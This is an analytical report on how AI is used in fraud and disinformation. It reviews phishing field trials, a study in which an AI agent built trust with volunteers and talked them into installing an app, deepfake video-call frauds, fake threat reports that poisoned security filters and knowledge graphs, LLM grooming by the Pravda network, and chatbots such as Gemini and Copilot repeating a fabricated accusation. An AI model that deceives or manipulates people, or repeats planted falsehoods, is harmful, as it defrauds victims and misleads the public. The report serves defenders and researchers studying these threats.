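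Staff in the trial knew that a phishing exercise was coming, though not when, which probably made them more careful. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, which could have allowed more of them to reach staff than in a real attack. This may have made little difference, because when the researchers ran 3,949 of the emails through the filter, it flagged only one.

Earlier field trials used AI to write emails but did not tailor them to individuals. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails inside a large university. According to Czybik and colleagues, this trial had 9,129 recipients, and the AI emails could match those written by people. They also describe a trial with 36,699 recipients in which click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies. The workplace and the pretext can evidently change the click rate more than whether a person or an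 AI wrote the email.

Older people are a frequent target of online fraud. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to it in 2024, according to FBI figures cited in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) each clicked on one of the 268 emails.

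This result shows that text from commercial chatbots can deceive some people, but Heiding and Lermen had no control group, so they can't tell whether the AI emails did better than ordinary ones. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### When personal details help

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much personal detail is worth including in a phishing email. The researchers asked 180 American workers for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. An AI model then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, at four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace, and the fourth included the colleague and the project. Participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing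 they were and said what they would do with them.

Each extra level added 2.4 points on a 100-point scale of convincingness, or about seven points from the lowest level to the highest. The odds that someone said they would click rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling across the same range. Participants were only stating what they would do and had been told to expect phishing, so this is weaker evidence than the German clicks. It fits the German finding that details help only when they are right. Participants trusted emails that matched their routines and became suspicious when a detail was wrong or when a colleague would never have made that request by email.

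As the detail increased, people who would not have clicked became more likely to delete the email and less likely to report it. This matters to employers because they can use a single report to warn everyone else.

Wrong details also cast doubt on a more alarming result from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026). The study used five AI models to write 17,916 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but never sent the emails to those people. Instead, 70 paid volunteers rated a small selection. Half saw AI emails and half saw real phishing emails from an industry database, and both groups also saw harmless business emails.

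| Group | Suspicion of phishing emails (1–5) | Suspicion of harmless emails (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 |
| Saw real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 |

Volunteers found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones. But the volunteers did not know the targets. A typical AI email contained 17 to 50 names, places and other specifics. Only one or two came from the target's posts, and the model had made up most of the rest. The volunteers could not have noticed the invented details, but the real recipient might have, and Francia and colleagues found that wrong details put people off.

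The real phishing emails were also an easy standard to beat. They came from a collection of reported phishing, so somebody had probably already recognised many of them as fraud. More successful emails would be less likely to end up in the collection. The experiment shows that AI phishing can look like normal correspondence to an outsider, but not that the 200 people would have clicked.

### Conversations that last for days

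Many frauds need more than one message. In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks or months, and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI agent could build that trust.

In one study, volunteers chatted by text with two new acquaintances for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were human. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) agreed to the AI's request and four (18%) to the human's. The volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI partner and sent it most of their messages.

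The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that these employees lacked a real scammer's months of practice. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, and some people may have preferred the second. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than investing one's savings. The study is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent outperforms a professional criminal, though it is good evidence that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week and use it to obtain a small favour.

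Some volunteers wondered whether they were talking to a machine, usually because their partner knew so much. Nearly all of them decided it was human, and one was reassured when his partner explained that he was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. They had apparently seen signs that it was an AI but did not act on them until they were given a reason to.

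The same researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on described daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, to polish their tone and to draft replies from the chat history. Nobody reported a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage. Senior staff still handled the final stage, in which the victim pays. The division of work was similar in the romance scam that OpenAI found targeting Indonesian men.

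Romance-baiting conversations are difficult to filter because individual messages may contain nothing wrong until the scammer asks for money. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated dialogues through three companies' moderation tools, and none of the tools correctly flagged any. One flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but only because it misclassified friendly remarks as something like harassment.

### Voices and video

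None of the experiments above used a cloned voice or a video call. A 2024 experiment by Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues came closer by having an AI system phone 240 volunteers who were playing a company's employees. Many gave up sensitive information, including some who had been warned about such calls. But the company was fictional, so the volunteers had less reason to protect its information than their own employer's. The best evidence that cloned voices and faces deceive people at work comes from actual frauds.

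The best-known case is that of Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and no longer had doubts.

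Everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee followed instructions to make 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the victim, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the company. Arup said that nobody had broken into its systems.

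According to the police, the criminals had prepared the video in advance from publicly available footage. The people on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction and gave orders, but there was no real conversation, and the meeting ended abruptly. The criminals therefore didn't need a video that could respond to unexpected questions. They only had to overcome one person's suspicion for a short time, and they did so with familiar faces after a written message had failed.

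A similar fraud in Singapore in March 2025 deceived its target, but the company got its money back. Someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom call in which the company's senior executives were deepfakes. The director sent about US$499,000, but became suspicious when the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong were able to recover the first payment because the director reported the fraud within days.

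A month earlier, criminals in Italy had telephoned several of the country's richest business people in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. They asked for money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. At least one, the former Inter Milan owner Massimo Moratti, heard what seemed to be the minister's voice and sent nearly €1 million. Police later found and froze the money in the Netherlands. A listener who has met the minister once or twice has little to compare a cloned voice with.

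These cases prove that synthetic voices and video can deceive experienced people into paying large sums. They can't show how often such attempts succeed, because companies have little reason to publicise the ones that fail. In one failed attempt that did become public, in July 2024, a caller using a clone of the Ferrari chief executive's voice rang another Ferrari executive and hung up when asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

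Fraud can also cause losses on this scale without AI. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook by sending them fake invoices in the name of a real supplier. The Arup employee had resisted a written message, so that fraud probably did depend on the video, but in other cases a well-timed email might have been enough.

### What AI does to the cost

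Evidence on cost is stronger than evidence on persuasion. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write an email by hand, while their AI system did the same work for roughly four cents. Czybik and colleagues reported a cost of three cents per email, including web searches and processor rental. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, who used Instagram posts they had already collected, paid less than one cent.

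AI-written emails can cost less per click than human-written ones even when they persuade a smaller share of recipients. In the German trial, the human researcher spent seven minutes per email and got 24.2% of recipients to click. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations, each email cost about 64 cents and each click cost $2.64. The AI emails cost three cents each and got 10.4% of recipients to click, which works out to 29 cents per click, about one-ninth of the cost for the human's emails.

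Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large. They say their profit estimates are probably too high, because they assume an average gain of $136 per victim and leave out the time needed to turn a click into money. They also estimate that building the system takes 260 hours of an engineer's work, which costs about $16,000. To recover that cost, an attacker would have to target 10,213 people under their middle assumption about how many clicks lead to payment, or 54,123 under their lowest. The engineering estimate dates from 2024, and by late 2026 AI models can do much of that programming, so the threshold has probably fallen.

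These savings matter most in frauds that take a little from each of many people. For someone trying to steal $25 million from one company, half an hour of research is a negligible expense, and AI is useful mainly for forging faces. But insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that cost was the main obstacle to automating the scam compounds, because trafficked workers still cost less than AI models billed by the message. That was in 2024 and 2025, and the researchers expected falling prices to change it.

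### How much fraud uses AI

Low costs should lead to more attacks, but this is harder to demonstrate. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to about 300,000 in 2023, which Heiding and colleagues cite as a sign of growing danger. Nearly all of that rise came too early for generative AI to explain it, since complaints had already reached about 300,000 in 2022 and ChatGPT only appeared that November. Francia and colleagues add that industry reports count different things, from complaints to confirmed break-ins, so they can't show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

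The 80% figure for AI use in ENISA's 2025 Threat Landscape gets the most attention. The summary applies it to all social engineering, but the original number is for phishing emails. It comes from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* of March 2025, which found some use of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails the company analysed over five months.

The number is therefore one company's estimate for the emails it examined, which may not resemble those sent worldwide. "Some use of AI" is also a very broad category, which includes having a chatbot translate an email from Russian or correct its spelling. Many office workers use AI for the same tasks, so a high share among phishing emails doesn't show that AI is making them more dangerous.

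It is also doubtful that anyone can recognise AI use so precisely in short emails. Egress, an email security firm that KnowBe4 bought in 2024, reported in October 2023 that AI detectors could not reliably judge 71.4% of phishing emails, mostly because the emails were too short. Detection may have improved since then, and a security company can examine technical traces as well as wording. But a figure given to a tenth of a percent is still probably more precise than the method allows.

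Most phishing emails now plausibly involve AI in some way, since many people use it to write. The claim that AI supports over 80% of all social engineering has no comparable basis, and planners should not use it.

### What victims report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, gives much smaller figures. Its report on 2025 counts 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion recorded that year. In business email compromise, where a criminal poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to redirect a payment, AI-related losses were $30 million out of about $3 billion, or 1%.

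The FBI's figure counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, and most victims have no way of knowing whether it was used. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues suggest that workers in scam compounds often use ChatGPT to translate messages, but someone who chatted with such a worker for two months would not find out. A clerk who received a well-written email from a false supplier would report the fraud without mentioning AI. For frauds carried out in writing, the figure almost certainly understates AI use, possibly by a lot.

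The label can also make the figure too high. A victim may blame a cloned voice when the caller was simply a good mimic on a bad line, and being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than being fooled by a stranger. Some victims may mention AI because the fraudster offered them shares in an AI company or a trading program that supposedly ran on AI, though the criminals may not have used any AI themselves.

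AI may not have caused a loss even when the loss is correctly labeled as AI-related. If AI played a part in half of all business email compromise losses, the AI-related total would be $1.5 billion instead of $30 million. But if most of those criminals used AI only to fix their grammar, they would probably have stolen much of the money anyway. To estimate what AI added, investigators would need to compare similar frauds with and without it, and complaint forms don't allow that comparison.

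The 4% and 80% figures are compatible because the first is the share of lost money that victims connected with AI, and the second is the share of emails in which a company detected AI. Neither measures how much criminals' access to AI increases people's losses.

The business email figure is also so small that a sharp rise next year might reflect only one fraud. Another case the size of Arup's would raise the $30 million by 85% if the victim recognised the deepfake and reported it to the FBI.

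## False information aimed at security teams and AI systems

Security teams routinely act on information they have not checked. Tens of thousands of new software flaws become public each year, along with lists of suspicious addresses and rumours of break-ins, and no company can verify them all. The machinery maker's security staff might read in an online forum that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the program its engineers use to log in from home. If they switch the program off and the post is false, the engineers lose a day's work, but waiting for confirmation could let criminals in if the post is true.

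Official confirmation of a security flaw can be slow. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, cite research that found relevant tweets up to 148 days before a flaw appeared in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Security teams therefore miss early warnings if they read only official sources, but reading unofficial sources as well exposes them to false information posted by attackers.

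Software increasingly does this reading. A typical system collects posts and reports, discards those unrelated to security, extracts details such as the address of a criminal's server, and sends them to a dashboard or an alert system. A false post can change what a company blocks or repairs, even if nobody there has read it. An attacker could use such a post to keep a team busy with an imaginary flaw while exploiting a real one.

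### Ten professionals and a small language model

Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) ran the founding experiment on AI-written threat reports, described in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further for 23 hours on security news, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave the model the first sentence of a genuine text and let it write the rest.

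One genuine text began by describing APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group. The model generated a continuation in which the group was Russian and based in Moscow, but APT41 is Chinese. In another case, the generated text had the right software product but the wrong version and the wrong kind of attack.

Ten cybersecurity professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then judged whether such texts were true. Each read 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes and could not use a search engine. Nobody saw a fake together with the genuine text it came from.

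| Type of text | Ratings | Marked true | Marked false | Share marked true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 280 | 206 | 74 | 73.6% |
| Fake | 280 | 220 | 60 | 78.6% |

Ranade and colleagues give the last figure as 78.5%, and they write in their abstract that the professionals were "equally likely" to accept fake and genuine texts. Their table supports this, since the five-point gap in favour of the fakes is small enough to be chance. Two other statements in the paper don't match the table. The paper says the professionals labelled "nearly all" the fakes as true, although they rejected 60 of them. It also gives their accuracy as 36.8%, but the table shows 266 correct answers out of 560, or 47.5%, which is about what they would have scored by guessing.

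The 78.5% also needs to be compared with the figure for genuine texts. The professionals marked 76% of all the texts as true, so they tended to accept whatever they read. The experiment shows that they couldn't tell fake texts from genuine ones, but not that the fakes were especially convincing. The abstract of the version that Ranade and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021 leaves out the comparison with genuine texts, which makes "equally likely" hard to interpret.

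Ten participants are too few to show how often the whole profession makes such mistakes, and all ten came from US defence contractors. The 560 ratings also aren't independent, because one participant who accepted everything would have made 28 of the 220 mistakes. The sample does support the more modest conclusion that long experience doesn't reliably protect people who have only the text to go on.

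Analysts at work usually have more information than the text alone. A quick search would have shown that APT41 is Chinese, but an analyst with hundreds of items to read won't look up each one. The professionals were best at spotting fakes with clumsy language. When the sentences were fluent, they tended to accept texts that combined unrelated products and attack methods. Language models now rarely write clumsily, so that clue has largely disappeared. Because the professionals were already guessing, they could hardly do worse in a repeat of the experiment if they judged by wording alone.

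### From a false sentence to a false database entry

Ranade and colleagues also tested what happens when software processes the fakes. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "this group uses this malware". One program picks out the names of attacks, tools and methods in a text, a second identifies how they are related, and the results go into the graph.

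Researchers tested programs that record information about cyberattacks in a graph by feeding them a fake text about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers compromised a supplier of network monitoring software. The fake said the attack involved a user clicking an icon to connect to a "killswitch service", and the programs recorded "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack methods. When the researchers then queried the graph for the SolarWinds attackers' methods, it returned four, two from genuine reports and two from the fake.

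This shows that such a system will store a falsehood if it receives one. The researchers put the text into their own system directly, so they did not test whether a filter or a source check would have stopped it. They also did not measure how many fakes would get through or whether any false alarms followed. An entry about clicking an icon would probably do little damage. The researchers suggest a more dangerous version, in which the attacker replaces an address in the fake with one they choose, so that the system learns to treat it as harmless. A defender's software might then ignore the server that was attacking it.

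### Later tests

Shafee and colleagues tested the filters that decide which posts a system keeps. They had chatbots write irrelevant text that looked like security news and measured how often the filters let it through. A specialised filter wrongly accepted 97% of it, and GPT-4o, used as the filter, accepted 75%.

These figures measure how well the filters sorted texts by subject, not whether they could detect false information. One example announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion (RCE) Module" with a performance rating of 10 out of 10. RCE normally stands for remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of flaw, and severity scores also run to 10. A filter that relies on such cues will mistake the announcement for a security warning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well do better, but even a perfect subject filter would accept a false report about a real product.

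The researchers see this as the first step towards two further attacks, which they call flooding and poisoning. In flooding, fake warnings take up a security team's time. Suppose a team receives 100 genuine warnings in a day and an attacker posts 1,000 fakes. If the filter lets through 75% of the fakes, the team also has to deal with those 750, which takes more than 62 hours at five minutes each. In poisoning, the accepted fakes end up in the data used to retrain the filter, which makes its later decisions worse.

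Several defences are possible, but each has drawbacks. Ranade and colleagues proposed looking for the language errors that models make, which no longer works well. They also proposed scoring reports by their source and their consistency with what is already known. Reading only trusted sources keeps out most fakes but misses early warnings from other sources. Shafee and colleagues add that lists of trusted sources go out of date and that attackers can take over a source on the list.

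Newer systems use AI agents that search for information and write the intelligence report themselves. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI in this kind of work. They found that researchers had tested the agents only in conditions where nobody was trying to deceive them. A good result in those tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent would handle a forged report well.

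An agent can also make up false information without any attacker being involved. This concern appears in more than twenty of the studies, but Palmieri and colleagues found only one such system where anyone had measured how often it happened across the whole process. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. Palmieri and colleagues recommend that AI help collect and sort information while people remain responsible for checking it.

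### Whether anyone has done it

There is no well-documented public case of an attacker corrupting a threat database with AI-written reports, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Shafee and colleagues note that confirmed cases of poisoning rarely become public, and a company that spends a week on the wrong flaw may never discover why.

Researchers at the security company McAfee described a similar real attack that used VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. Somebody made many altered copies of one piece of ransomware and uploaded them, and several defence systems that learned from VirusTotal classified the copies as members of the same ransomware family. However, the false information was in program files, and the attack did not need a language model.

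In January 2021, Google reported that government-backed hackers, whom it linked to North Korea, were using fake accounts and a blog about software flaws to approach security researchers. Ranade and colleagues present this as an attempt to draw researchers away from credible sources. Google's account suggests a simpler purpose. The hackers were targeting specific security experts, using false information as bait, and sent some of them a programming project that contained malware.

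False claims of data theft may be both the most common form and the crudest. Criminals on web forums say they have stolen a company's data when they are offering old or invented records. According to Shafee and colleagues, news media and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone has checked them, and defenders waste effort as a result. Criminals don't need AI to make such a claim, though AI could produce a convincing sample of fake customer records to support it.

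### Bogus vulnerability reports

The best-documented burden on defenders comes from people who mostly wanted money. Many software projects run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The curl project ran one for its free program, which transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Anyone can use a chatbot to write a plausible report of a flaw in curl's code within minutes. The volunteers who maintain curl then have to read the code to find out whether the flaw exists.

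Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability, and that about 20% looked like what he called AI slop. Three or four people examined each report, for anything from half an hour to a few hours. At the lower end, with three people spending half an hour each:

20 reports per genuine flaw × 1.5 hours = 30 hours of work per genuine flaw

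In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were genuine, which works out to 10 hours or less. AI explains only part of the difference, because about three-quarters of the 2025 reports were neither genuine nor obviously machine-written.

Most of the senders probably weren't trying to harm curl, and some may have believed what the chatbot told them, which would make their reports misinformation rather than disinformation. The reports still affected the volunteers much as a deliberate flood would have.

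The project first threatened to ban people who sent such reports, then stopped paying for any reports at the end of January 2026. It still accepted unpaid reports but warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. It moved its reporting to a different platform, found that it worked badly, and moved back in March without restoring the bounty.

By April 2026 the problem had changed, and Stenberg was describing a flood of reports, many of them really good. Signs of this had appeared in autumn 2025, when a researcher used AI tools to compile a list of suspected bugs in curl that led to about 50 fixes. Better models make false reports more convincing, but they also help honest reporters check suspected bugs before reporting them.

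That reassurance applies mainly to claims that someone can test. If a report describes a way to crash curl, a volunteer can try it. A reader has no similar way to test a claim that a certain group is preparing to attack machinery makers, so better AI may help the forger of such a claim more than it helps the reader.

### LLM grooming and data voids

Like the security team's software, chatbots that search the web summarise pages by strangers for someone who probably won't read the originals. Propagandists can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. A false page can enter a model's training data, which affects answers months later, or the chatbot can find the page when a user asks a question, which can happen within hours.

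LLM grooming means flooding the web with false content so that chatbots learn or retrieve it and then repeat it. The main suspect is the Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, a group of websites that pose as local news outlets in dozens of countries. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes millions of articles, many copied from Russian state media and translated automatically. Researchers suspected that the sites were intended for software partly because few people read them.

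PISM argues that repeating a claim across many articles leads a model to treat it as true. As evidence, it cites a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, and reports that more than 33% of the chatbots tested repeated Russian disinformation. NewsGuard's figure was actually the share of answers that did so. All ten chatbots it tested repeated at least one of the false claims.

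A team led by Maxim Alyukov challenged the grooming explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025, blaming data voids, or gaps in reliable information, instead. Under the grooming explanation, the sheer number of Pravda articles changes what chatbots treat as true, so the network's claims should turn up in answers on all sorts of subjects. If data voids are responsible, the claims should turn up mainly where chatbots can find little else.

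The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about Russian disinformation claims. Some questions were about widely discussed claims, such as the story that the United States runs biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Others were very specific, such as whether NATO had a facility in a particular Ukrainian town. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. 8% referred to Pravda sites, and most of those warned the user about the source or disputed the claim. The references came mostly in answers to the specific questions, as we would expect if the data void explanation is correct.

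The results differ greatly from NewsGuard's, partly because the questions were different. NewsGuard starts with claims it knows to be false and asks about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. This tests chatbots under pressure, so the results overstate how often an ordinary user would receive a falsehood. The table adds two other NewsGuard audits, one from January 2026 and one reported by Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

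| Test | Subject of the questions | Chatbots or AI tools | Answers repeating falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, July 2024, in Lawfare | Claims from one Russian operation, Storm-1516 | 10 | 31.75% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | Pravda claims, general and specific | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Controversial topics in the news | 11 | Over 28% |

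The rate in NewsGuard's audits did not rise between 2024 and 2026, as it might have if the Pravda network had been steadily contaminating chatbots. This is only slight evidence against the grooming theory, because the claims and tools changed from one audit to the next. The Harvard study is also limited, because it used a small set of questions and the chatbots of mid-2025, and it could not examine the training data. It is good evidence that mass publication had not broadly changed chatbots' answers by then, but it can't show whether the network's operators were trying to change them.

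A case from 2026 fits the data void explanation well. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports that NewsGuard asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about a claim, falsely attributed to Human Rights Watch, that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza River to avoid the draft. Claude repeated the claim, which eleven Pravda sites had carried. Ukrainian officials put deaths on all the country's borders at 70 in four years, but few news outlets would have had reason to write about that river.

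Grooming and data voids need different remedies. To counter grooming, a developer would remove the network's pages from its training data and block its sites in searches. When there is a data void, the chatbot has to recognise that it has found very little, and someone has to publish reliable information. Blocking nearly 300 known sites would help with the Tisza story, but not with a falsehood that starts on social media.

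### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a young man speaking to the camera. He said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when Talarico was his teacher at a school in San Antonio. The accusation was false. The account used the name of a real former pupil, and Talarico had taught at the school from 2011 to 2013, so anyone who checked those details would have found them correct.

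The former pupil told Lead Stories the next day that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He thought someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page. The man's lips in the video didn't quite match the sound, and his body and the background were unusually still. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, also judged the video likely to be AI-generated (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). The pupil's denial is the strongest evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognise AI-generated video.

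According to *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, the account dated from September. About 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, and then larger political accounts shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the video had over 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. A week later, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares. The crude lip movements evidently didn't stop the video from spreading, which supports the sceptics' view that a fake doesn't have to be very good.

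Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblowers. The analysis company Graphika made the link with high confidence, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), another partisan newsletter. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 content. The story was also nearly identical to one from 2024, in which a supposed former pupil made accusations against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

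Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Mark Warner and Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, also blamed Russia for a wider campaign against candidates for Congress. They did not publish the underlying intelligence. Neither the Russian embassy nor CISA, which had publicly identified some Russian fakes in earlier elections, answered the Associated Press's questions about the videos.

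Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Both companies had announced safeguards in September for the midterm elections. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, because a fake witness had accused him, but a useful answer would have added that the only source was an anonymous account and that no news organisation had confirmed the accusation.

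Lead Stories documented the data void without using the term. Its reporter searched Google News and Yahoo News for the accusation on 21 October and found no matching reports from established outlets. A human reader might doubt the accusation given this lack of coverage, but the chatbots apparently answered using whatever they could find.

The models are very unlikely to have learned the claim so quickly in training, which takes far longer than a day. They more probably picked it up from a live search or from the wording of the question. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or merely benefited from them. The operation could already reach people directly. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* reports that five of Storm-1516's false stories, which chatbots also repeated,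 received 55.8 million views on social media between December 2024 and March 2025.

Storm-1516 maintains websites that could supply chatbots with material. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), which calls the operation CopyCop, identified at least 200 new sites in about six months, probably filled with AI-generated articles. But fake news sites also make a story look respectable to people, so the number of sites doesn't establish whether they are meant for chatbots.

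The case also shows that the term "data void" can misleadingly suggest an accident. Some voids arise because nobody has written about a small town or a river, but people can also create one by inventing an event. The assault on the pupil never happened, so no newspaper could have covered it before 20 October, and the only information available came from the operation itself. Anyone who invents a sufficiently new and specific story has this advantage until someone denies it.

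NewsGuard's test suggests that anyone who becomes the subject of a fake should immediately publish a short, clearly dated denial on their own website, where a chatbot's search can find it. For example, if the video of the energy minister started to spread and the grid operator only made a statement to journalists that evening, chatbots' searches would find no denial from it for most of the day.

Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information is scarce or comes from few sources, as many search engines do. That seems better than refusing to answer. A chatbot that stayed silent until several large outlets had confirmed a story would have ignored the Talarico video, but it would also ignore a small newspaper that first uncovered a real scandal.

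## Whether it changes public opinion and elections

The false accusation against James Talarico got more than 850,000 views in a day, but nobody knows whether it lost him any votes. Discussions of AI and elections often confuse three measures: how much false content people produce, how many others see it, and how much it changes what they believe or do.

An increase in the production of misinformation, its reach or its effect on belief doesn't necessarily increase the other two. Someone could use AI to make 1,000 versions of the energy minister's video that get 20 views each, or one version that gets two million. There is strong evidence that AI increases production. Reach is harder to measure, and the effect on belief depends heavily on whether people will sit through a political conversation with a chatbot.

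### Production and reach

The EEAS found that AI was used in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 (27%), up from 41 the year before. Russian and Chinese operators used it to write and translate articles, clone voices and make images. During Germany's election campaign, for example, fake Russian accounts shared AI-generated pictures of a country sinking into chaos and crime.

In her foreword to the report, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that AI use has "increased exponentially". Two years of figures can't show exponential growth, and changes in monitoring may explain part of the increase. Analysts will count more AI use if they start following a network that already relied on it, or if they get better at recognising cloned voices. They will count less if fakes become good enough to pass as real footage.

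Better recognition probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If AI had been just as common in 2024, analysts would have missed 106 of 147 cases that year (72%). Missing that many is hard to believe for crude images and videos, but more plausible for text.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the amount of content. The 540 incidents contained about 43,000 posts, videos and other items, an average of 80 each, so the 147 AI incidents could include a few hundred synthetic items or many thousands. The EEAS found 88% of the material on X, partly because fake accounts are easy to create there and partly because X's data is easier to get. The EEAS would have more trouble detecting a campaign like the one before the Czech election, which used hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts.

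The EEAS reports that much of the AI material was poor and that few real users engaged with it. It says average viewers could easily tell that the AI videos from Storm-1516, the Russian operation linked to the Talarico video, were fake. But it gives no engagement figures, and NewsGuard counted 55.8 million views for five of Storm-1516's stories about France. Both accounts could be right, since people can scroll past a video without reacting and bots can inflate view counts. The EEAS also describes AI videos that impersonate real people as increasingly credible, so its judgement of quality may not apply to the best fakes, which its analysts are also most likely to miss.

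### A Russian site before and after AI

We know unusually well how AI affected one propaganda site, DC Weekly, because its operators forgot to delete the model's notes. The site was part of a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Morgan Wack and three colleagues studied it in *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus* that shares its main title with the separate study of influencers and consultants mentioned earlier.

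They analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators mostly copied stories from outlets such as the Russian broadcaster RT and changed little except the outlet's name. The operators then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. One article still contained a note that it "adopts a cynical tone" about the US government and NATO.

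After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues took that earlier level from the site's busier months, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and using those would have exaggerated the gain. Their measure of topic diversity also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase that they call almost double. They had no similar site without AI for comparison, and the site might have published more that autumn anyway, because Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch.

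The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The AI versions were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible. The study compared AI rewrites with articles copied from other outlets, so it doesn't show how AI compares with Russia's own propaganda writers.

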